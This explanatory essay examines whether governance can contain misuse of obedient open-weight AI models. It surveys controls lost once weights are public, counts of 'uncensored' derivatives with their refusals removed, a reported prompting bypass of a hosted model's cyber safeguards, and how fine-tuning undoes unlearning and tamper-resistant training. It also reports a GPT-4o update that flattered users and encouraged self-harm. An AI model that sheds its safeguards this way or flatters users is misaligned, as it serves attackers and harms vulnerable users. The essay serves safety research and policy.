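# Open-Weight Release and the Assumption That Governance Will Handle the Misuse of Obedient AI Models

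## Leaving misuse to governance: the assumption and the objection from open weights

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them. Many alignment researchers deliberately work on a narrower problem, which is how to build systems that do what the operator (whoever directs the system) intends. They leave the question of whether the operator intends something decent to law, institutions and the other means by which societies restrain people who want to do harm. Open-weight release makes this division of labour harder to sustain. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can then download the model, change it and run it where neither the developer nor a regulator can see. Critics object that governance can no longer control misuse at that point, and that the researchers who were counting on governance have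 left the problem unsolved.

According to Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Much of the disagreement is about which capabilities should count as dangerous.

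### What an obedient model is

The usual reference for the limited version of the task is *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, a short post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). It calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property researchers now call intent alignment. Christiano compares A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned system would also try to find out what H wants, weighing the importance of a question against the annoyance of asking it.

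Christiano describes this definition as extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He deliberately kept it narrow because a broader definition would include problems that he considered much less urgent and that probably call for quite different techniques. One consequence is that the definition concerns only the relation between a human principal and that person's AI agent, so third parties matter only as far as the principal cares about them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post critical of the approach, makes this point about the standard definitions, drawing on a summary by Cullen O'Keefe.

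*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives a fuller account of what solving the technical problem would mean. Systems would follow the principles, regulations and instructions they receive, in intent as well as in wording, even on tasks too complex for people to supervise directly. People could also examine a system and get a faithful account of its reasoning and actions. Barak expects systems to get closer and closer to this state, but without guarantees. He explicitly does not require them to love humanity, or to be incapable of carrying out harmful instructions if someone gives them such instructions or trains them further to accept them.

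An obedient model reliably does what its operator intends, whether the intention is good or bad. Suppose a nurse asks one to write a warm text message that will persuade an elderly patient to phone the clinic after missing two appointments. A fraudster asks the same model for an equally warm message to the same man that will get him to phone a number and read out his bank details. The two tasks are nearly identical, because in both the model has to find a tone that an anxious reader will trust and foresee the reasons he might not call. Only the nurse's request reflects the patient's interests, because the nurse cares about them. Better alignment helps both users, since a model that cut corners or misreported its own work would be less useful to the fraudster too.

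Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI agents. They argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They also argue that, in principle, other approaches to alignment could avoid adding to it.

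Barak's systems follow principles and regulations as well as instructions, so a developer can tell a model never to assist with fraud, and the model will then refuse to help the fraudster out of obedience to the developer. This works as long as the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which is why it matters a good deal who is running the model.

### A definition and a bet

People who discuss intent alignment often conflate the claim that misuse is not part of the definition of alignment with the claim that someone else will deal with misuse. The first is a decision about what a word covers. It may be convenient or awkward, but no fact about fraud or weapons could show it to be false. The second is a prediction about courts, police forces, companies and regulators, and events could prove it wrong. The full prediction, called the governance assumption, is that laws, institutions and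 other social controls will keep the misuse of obedient models within tolerable bounds.

Christiano committed to the definition, but in the sources discussed here he does not promise that the other problems are being handled well. His talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019) splits the problem into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI, and misuse fits most naturally under coping with impacts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that his conception of the alignment problem was slightly narrow and that his 10% estimate of the risk left out most of what people normally worry about. The estimate covered only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that is not even trying to. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he again distinguished that failure from other ways in which AI could go poorly.

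In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd accepts the narrow target but doubts that governance will succeed. His ideal system resembles a good employee who does what the boss means and checks before doing anything drastic, and he thinks developers will probably aim for something like it. But he thinks the most likely outcome is that technical alignment succeeds and what he calls societal alignment fails. He fears, among other things, that too many people will control obedient systems. Barak is more hopeful. He lists several dangers that would remain after a technical solution, including a surveillance state, but thinks the world can cope with some badly directed AIs if responsible actors control most of the computing power and defence gains an edge over attack.

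There are sensible reasons for making this bet. Researchers can study the technical problem years ahead without guessing what governments will do. Courts and police already deal with people who misuse powerful tools, and a machine-learning specialist may have little to add to their work. Governance also only has to keep misuse tolerable. It does not prevent all fraud today, and the assumption does not require it to prevent all fraud committed with AI, so even a low, steady rate of such crimes would not refute the assumption.

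The objection from open weights is to the forecast that governance will handle misuse, which is separate from the definition of intent alignment. A critic who rejects intent alignment because a criminal could use an aligned model has mistaken the definition for a forecast. But researchers can't defend the forecast by replying that misuse is out of scope, because that only explains what the term covers.

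### Weights, and the safeguards that come with them

The models behind chatbots are networks of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights, over a very large number of examples, until the model performs well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and largest stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. But the finished weights are data, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying for the training again.

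Most people use hosted models. The company keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the company offers the weights for anyone to download. There are arrangements in between, such as services that let customers adapt a model without ever handing over its weights. "Open source" is a common but loose name for open-weight models. Strictly, it also implies a permissive licence and the release of training code and data, which most developers of open-weight models keep back. For misuse the important line is the publication of the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical boundary there, and takes from earlier work five properties that set models beyond it apart:

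- more people have access to them
- users can customise them more freely
- users can adapt and run them locally
- nobody can withdraw access
- nobody can monitor or moderate use

Local adaptation usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on far less data than the original training used. Bengio and colleagues mention highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. The same procedure that lets a hospital improve a model's medical notes also lets a criminal make a model better at crime.

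Developers protect models against misuse in two places. They can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, or by taking dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also add safeguards to the service that delivers the model, such as filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts for signs of abuse, and banning customers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user can trivially switch the filter off.

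Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that a developer also loses the ability to withdraw a model once its weights are open. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A hosted model also puts the developer's rules above a fraudster's instructions, whereas an obedient model running on the fraudster's own machine follows the rules he sets.

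The benefits of open weights also come from this absence of central control. People can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves, or keep sensitive data on their own devices. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Alexander thinks an AI can truly be its user's property only if its weights are open, and he fears a future in which people depend on whatever a few companies permit.

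### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. An obedient model serves a bad intention as well as a good one.
2. To keep misuse within tolerable bounds, governance relies on someone being able to control how people use models.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can control how people use the copies.
4. Users can remove the safeguards inside the weights.
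5. Some capabilities would allow a few people to do intolerable harm.
6. Therefore, where an open-weight model has such a capability, the governance assumption fails.

Alexander summarizes the middle steps by writing that open-weight AI is impossible to align permanently against misuse, since its creator may train it not to hack but anyone can retrain it to hack. He is nonetheless neutral about open release. The argument needs premise 4 because a refusal that nobody could train away would remain in every copy, and losing control over use would then matter much less. Premise 5 limits the conclusion. Societies tolerate a lot of fraud, and a person could accept all six steps and still want developers to publish most of their models.

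The premises need very different kinds of evidence. The claim that obedient models serve bad intentions follows more or less from the definitions, as the examples of the nurse and the fraudster show. It is still unclear how far particular training methods make a model more useful to malicious people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung address this question by comparing technical approaches to alignment.

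Premise 2, that governance depends on control over use, is a claim about institutions, and it is easy to accept too quickly. No authority controls how people use kitchen knives, but the law punishes stabbings afterwards. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer without knowing which model wrote the message that led to it. The premise can be tested by listing the available controls and sorting them by whether they need a company standing between the user and the model. Bengio and colleagues list several that do not, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they find little concrete evidence on how effective such measures are against harms involving AI.

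The loss of control after publication (premise 3) depends on how many people download a model, who uploads it again, and what happens when a website takes it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, removal from the large hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but motivated ones can still find copies. So the loss of control may be a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research goal, on the grounds that prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public.

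Experiments can directly test the removal of built-in safeguards. Researchers fine-tune a protected model to comply with harmful requests, then record how much data and computing power this took and how much of the model's general ability remains. The useful result is how difficult removal is, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard.

The premise that a few people could do intolerable harm is the hardest to test, because nobody can run the real experiment. Researchers rely instead on substitutes, such as trials of whether novices do better at part of a dangerous task when a model helps them, or the record of past attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.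 That is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of showing that the models would give such help.

Applying the conclusion to an actual release requires knowing whether open-weight models have the capability yet, which depends on how far they trail the best hosted models. It also requires knowing the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series can add an acceptable amount of risk compared with what was available just before it, while the series as a whole adds a great deal.

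## Controls that depend on the developer, and who can replace them after release

Suppose a man wants to steal patient records from a clinic, and asks a hosted model to write a program that exploits a flaw in the clinic's booking software. The company that runs the model has several chances to stop him. He needs an account, so the company can ask who he is, or at least require a payment card. A filter, usually a smaller AI model, checks his request before it reaches the main model. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, and another filter checks its output. The company also logs the exchange. If its staff later notice what he is doing, they can close his account and give the logs to the police. They can also retrain the filters to block the method he used to get past them, whoever tries it next, and as a last resort they can take the model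 offline.

Publishing the weights ends some of these controls and weakens others, and a few pass to other companies.

| Control | On a hosted model, the company | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | asks for a name, a payment card or an employer | Passes to sites that distribute the weights and companies that run the model for customers. Nobody checks a person who already has a copy. |
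| Input filter | blocks dangerous requests | Ends on private machines. A company hosting the model can add its own. |
| Trained refusal | trains the model to decline | Weakens. It travels with the weights, but users can train it away. |
| Output filter | blocks dangerous answers | Ends on private machines. A company hosting the model can add its own. |
| Logging | keeps requests and answers for review | Ends for the developer. A hosting company can log its own customers. |
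| Account ban | cuts the user off | Ends for private copies. Sites and hosting companies can close their own accounts. |
| Referral to police | hands over account records | Passes to victims, banks and hosting companies, who usually know less. |
| Patch | updates the service for everyone at once | Weakens. The developer can publish a safer version, but users decide whether to install it. |
| Withdrawal | switches the model off | Weakens. Sites can stop new downloads, but existing copies keep working. |

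*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar exercise to a whole safety policy. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of large models, and it adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on verifying users' identities, restricting the service's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deployed the model. All three measures require the developer to control the interface between user and model. The open-weight version therefore puts most of the effort into steps before release and leaves much of the rest to other companies.

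Controls on hosted models are also imperfect. Users get around filters and refusals with jailbreaks, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers have used to undo a hosted model's refusals. Companies also don't always look for misuse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists poor tracking of terms-of-service violations among the gaps that experts described. Open release therefore replaces patchy control with much less control, and how much is lost depends partly on how well the hosted controls worked.

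### An order that switched off two models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic use the last control in the table. Anthropic had released two hosted models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

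Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes its legal form as a licence requirement, under which Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

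The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Working with the government, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return the same day.

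The merits of the order are debatable. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, called the bypass minor and said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the order left the same ability available to anyone who had downloaded Kimi. But the episode clearly demonstrated control after release. One letter stopped hundreds of millions of people from using a model within hours, and a single new filter later changed what all of them could get from it.

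The order worked because both models ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could have deleted the files from its own page three days later, and other sites could have removed their copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends removing the files when a release goes wrong, because halting downloads can still slow the spread. But, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the copies already downloaded would have kept working, many of them in countries where a US directive has no force. Their owners would have received the improved filter only if they chose to install it.

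### Who can run and change a large open model

The main constraint on who can use a copy of the weights is whether their computer has enough memory to hold them. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, a form of compression called quantization, reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes with some loss of quality. A good laptop has enough memory for that. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in November about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of this size, on his own laptop.

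Even at four bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes of memory, which in practice means a server with several specialised chips. Such servers can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though cloud companies rent them by the hour. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes both computing power and expertise.

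That barrier gets lower over time for any fixed level of ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A capability that needs a rented server this year may therefore run on a desktop computer before long, and the people who downloaded the larger model in the meantime will still have it.

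The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks.
- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

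Somebody only has to do the difficult work once, so the number of people in the upper tiers is a poor measure of the danger. A professional team can strip the refusals out of a model and upload the modified copy, called a derivative, for ordinary users to download and run. On a hosted service, customers generally have to get past the filters themselves, and a popular jailbreak is more likely to come to the company's attention and stop working.

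### Counts of derivatives without safeguards

People have published thousands of these derivatives, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given in November 2025, said that a search there for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a common label for models with their refusals edited out) turned up some 7,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, counted 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched with 55 terms in several languages, went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates. They ended up with 12,360 repositories (a repository is one project's page of files), made up of:

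- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies
- 547 merges of several models
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

These figures come from different search methods, so they don't form a growth curve, and the last one counts repositories, which often hold the same weights in different packaging. The models counted are also a small part of Hugging Face, which had more than two million public models and 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The breakdown is more informative than the total, because it shows more than two compressed copies for each original, made by other people to fit smaller computers.

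In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj tested whether the labels are accurate. He collected 8,608 repositories and gave 20 representative modified models a set of unsafe prompts, such as requests for election disinformation or help in committing crimes. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Small models sometimes complied as readily as models five times their size. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

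A model that complies with every request can still write a program that doesn't work. Download counts are also hard to interpret. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 180 million in all, but automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and many people want an uncensored model for writing fiction or testing their own security. The counts do show that an offender no longer needs to know how to remove safeguards. He may not even have to look for a suitable model, because *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build in, recommend or default to one.

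### What model-sharing sites can do

Sites like Hugging Face are the obvious candidates to take over some of the developer's controls. They can delete a derivative model, close the account that posted it, or require people to identify themselves before downloading. Tse and colleagues regard these sites as the natural place for customer checks once the developer no longer controls access.

Hosting sites can disrupt the distribution of modified models by closing a small number of accounts. Sokhansanj found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so closing their accounts would interrupt most downloads, at least until the owners opened new accounts or moved elsewhere. Customer checks at the point of download also stop working once one approved person uploads the weights to a site without such checks.

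So far the sites have used these powers sparingly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of the uncensored models, and the flag was a label saying that the content was not for all audiences. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular Spaces, which are small applications that run models on Hugging Face itself. The investigators also set up some Spaces of their own to see what people asked for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. This reflects worse on Hugging Face than the presence of uncensored files does, because Spaces run on the site, where it could filter requests as a hosted service does.

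Some developers try to govern their models after release by attaching conditions, such as a ban on use for surveillance or malware. These conditions are written in a licence file or a description page beside the weights, so they carry over to a derivative only if its publisher restates them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often publishers do so.

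In October 2025, researchers collected the public details of 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face. They used tags, descriptions and file names to identify just over a million links between parent models and their descendants. They selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program that scored licence texts determined whether each descendant still showed a restriction. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of those it marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones.

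The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a third would still show one after two steps and a fifth after three. Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could tell from public documents what rules applied to a model. They counted a model as auditable unless its own licence information was missing or the record of its ancestors left the answer unclear. After one step, 38% of models were auditable. The share rose above half at some depths between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the depth at which the share drops below 20% the governance horizon, and put it at seven steps.

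The loss at the first round of modification matters more than the horizon, because many people use first-generation models, most of which already fail the test, and very few use models near the seventh generation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that only about 7% went to models two or more rounds of modification away from the original.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a library of Python software packages where each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form. They started from packages under a strict licence and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were, from 0 to 1. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. So the decline in AI models has a lot to do with how people keep records, and is not simply a result of sharing things freely.

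The same team's simulations suggest that better rules could help. Requiring derivatives to inherit their parents' restrictions had no effect until a site enforced it on more than half of the models with missing licences, because many model families have no clear upstream restriction to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive default where no parent supplied one, worked better. It raised the average horizon from 7 steps to 8.5 when the site enforced it on half of those models, and to 19.8 at three quarters, though with wide uncertainty.

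All this concerns documentation. A visible restriction helps an honest hospital that wants to know what it may do with a model, and a developer who wants to sue someone for breaking the terms. It does not stop someone who is after the clinic's records and ignores the licence. Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction can remain legally binding after it is no longer displayed, and can be unenforceable even while it is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes better documentation for derivatives, also accepts that documents need to be backed by misuse detection and legal enforcement.

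### Companies that host open models

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, by sending requests to a company that runs it on its own servers. That company can restore almost every control in the table for those customers. It can check identities, filter, log and ban, and it can withdraw the model from its service. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has mapped the firms along this supply chain and what each could do.

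Hosts mostly decide for themselves whether to apply these controls. A customer who finds one host too strict can move to another, and some hosts may advertise that they have no filters. Law can counter these incentives. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable for defective products. The EU's AI Act can also treat a firm that significantly modifies a model as its provider, with a provider's duties. But removing refusals takes very little computing power, so it may not count as a significant modification, which Gomes calls a regulatory blind spot.

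*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with the same difficulty. The code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream firms.

Nobody has a good substitute for the developer's logs. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with officials and outside experts and reviewed 87 papers on how to monitor AI systems in use. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and the report lists the effects of these models as a barrier to large-scale monitoring. It also lists who should do the monitoring as an open question. The report collects expert opinion and does not measure how much misuse goes unseen, which would be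 difficult.

Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways to learn how an open model is being misused. A developer can study abuse of a comparable hosted model and assume that the open one is being abused in similar ways, or can examine derivatives that people post in public. Researchers are also working on ways to tell which original model a derivative came from, including hidden marks in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute compares these marks to fingerprints in a criminal investigation. People can remove them with some effort, and they only help once an investigator has a copy of the model.

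### Cloud companies and chips

Someone who doesn't want a hosting company reading his requests can rent a server and install a derivative model himself. The cloud company then knows who pays and how many chips he uses, but it does not normally inspect what runs on them, and hospitals and banks would object if it did. Customer checks could still catch someone who rents enough machines to run the largest models, if the checks were reliable. Anthropic's inability to sort its own users by nationality in June suggests that a payment card would not be enough for such checks.

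Gomes would rather build safeguards into hardware than simply restrict open-weight models. He thinks restrictions alone would push people towards unsupervised services and deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers. He draws on a proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a small extra processor to each AI chip. The processor could certify what the chip had done, for instance that a training run had stayed below a given size, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or a group of governments.

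He proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing. The most capable models would be tied to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to check in periodically with an authority, which would restrict the performance of any that didn't. A machine without a network connection could run on a licence that expires unless renewed.

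These rules are better suited to controlling the construction of new models than the misuse of published ones. A threshold for recording training runs would miss the removal of safeguards, as EU law does, because removing them takes so little training. Tying a model to approved installations comes too late when thousands of people already have the weights, unless chips also blocked every unrecognised model, which would be far more intrusive than the rules Gomes proposes.

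Another difficulty is that the scheme would not cover every chip. Gomes accepts that older data-centre chips would stay in use for years without any of these functions, and that the scheme needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia and TSMC. Chips are also smuggled. US prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes replies that people fit locks even though locks don't prevent every burglary. This argument is reasonable for large data centres, where new chips gradually replace old ones, but weaker for laptops and gaming computers, which can already run many of the published derivatives.

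Consistent with this, Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A company that needs thousands of new chips has to go through several of them, but someone running a month-old derivative of an open-weight model on a laptop can avoid them all.

### What is left on private hardware

Suppose he is the one who wants the clinic's records. The site he downloaded the model from may have a record of his visit, among thousands of others, but he could also have got the file from a friend. He uses no hosting company or cloud account, and his computer sends no usage records to anyone. Whoever made the derivative has already removed the refusals. In his case, none of the controls in the table remain, and no other company has taken any of them over.

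Breaking into the clinic is still a crime, whichever tool he uses. Police can trace the intrusion through the clinic's network records, watch for the stolen files on sale, and trace the payments. If they identify him, they can seize his laptop, where they may find the model and perhaps his prompts. But they have to identify him without a developer who saw the requests and knew whose account they came from, and they usually start after the records have been stolen. It is less clear whether anyone else involved is legally liable. Tse and colleagues report that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

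Premise 2 of the objection, that governance needs control over how people use models, is therefore too strong as a general claim. The governance assumption can still hold if the law only punishes crimes afterwards, provided that victims recover and most offenders want to avoid prison. The assumption is much weaker when offenders are beyond the reach of the police, do not care about punishment, or can do so much damage at once that arresting them afterwards hardly helps.

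## How well built-in safeguards survive further training

When a model runs on private hardware, only the safeguards in its weights can hinder a user. Premise 4 of the objection is that users can remove those too. This is clearly true of trained refusals, which people with modest skills and small budgets have removed from large open-weight models within days of release.

A July 2026 pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist requests graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Overall, the models refused outright 57% of the time. Two of the 27 were derivatives whose makers had removed the refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but Sokhansanj's average for 20 modified models was similarly high, at 80%. Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have looked for safeguards that limit what a model can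 do as well as what it will do.

### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it on much less data to follow instructions and decline certain requests. This refusal training rewards the model for declining when it recognises such a request, but does not require it to forget the answer. A model trained on thousands of virology papers keeps what it learned from them but also learns when to withhold it.

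In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe pretraining as giving models abilities more or less indiscriminately, while later training makes those abilities usable. They consider an ability already present in the pretrained model extremely hard to remove. Past attempts to remove such abilities mostly support their view.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model further on two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject and one about other subjects. A common method pushes the model's internal activity on the hazardous text towards a random pattern and keeps its activity on the other text close to what it was. If this works, the model does little better than guessing on questions about dangerous viruses but answers questions about history as well as before.

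To see how long unlearning lasts, researchers usually fine-tune the model on the removed subject and repeat the questions at intervals. They measure the fine-tuning in tokens or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. Casper and colleagues report in their review that fine-tuning has consistently undone unlearning within dozens of steps. The best result they know of from independent testing is several hundred steps.

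Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge even when the training data isn't about that subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the common removal method to Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would give 25%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, excluding the life sciences, and the score rose to 78.3%.

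Instructions on other subjects can't have taught the model much virology. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and unlearning had only interfered with the model's use of it. Even a well-meaning company that fine-tunes such a model on its own paperwork could therefore make the hazardous knowledge usable again without noticing.

### Training against tampering

Around 2024, several research groups tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Typically, the developer simulates an attacker during training. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model, the developer measures how much of the unwanted ability has come back, and the training procedure adjusts the original weights so that the next similar attack restores less of it. After many rounds, the unwanted ability should be slow to return when someone fine-tunes the model.

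Developers of such defences often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the models did worse in other people's tests. According to Casper and colleagues, the limit of several hundred steps applies even to methods designed specifically to resist tampering, and the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason the defences fail is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any settings. The review suggests training against a wider range of attacks or starting during pretraining, but acknowledges that safeguards added to a finished model may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

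### Leaving the knowledge out

With filtering, the developer removes documents on the hazardous subject from the pretraining data, so there is much less to suppress afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this resists tampering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. That size is small by current standards but large for an experiment that requires repeating the whole of pretraining.

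Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of key terms, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small AI model that the researchers had trained to separate hazardous biology from the harmless kind. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. For the strictest version of the filter, they skipped the second stage and removed everything the list had caught, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main training data and included many harmless ones.

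The researchers measured the effect with questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology showed no overall loss, although the researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

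The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. They left out the best-known tamper-resistant method of 2024 because earlier tests had found it weak against fine-tuning and harmful to the model's other abilities. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text containing no hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

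### Ten thousand steps against several hundred

The two figures don't contradict each other, because they apply to different defences. Several hundred steps is the limit for safeguards added to a model that already has the knowledge, where an attacker only needs to bring it back into use. To misuse a filtered model, the attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes far more text. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step covered about 30,000 tokens, so 300 steps of that size would total about 9 million tokens, compared with 300 million for the filtered model.

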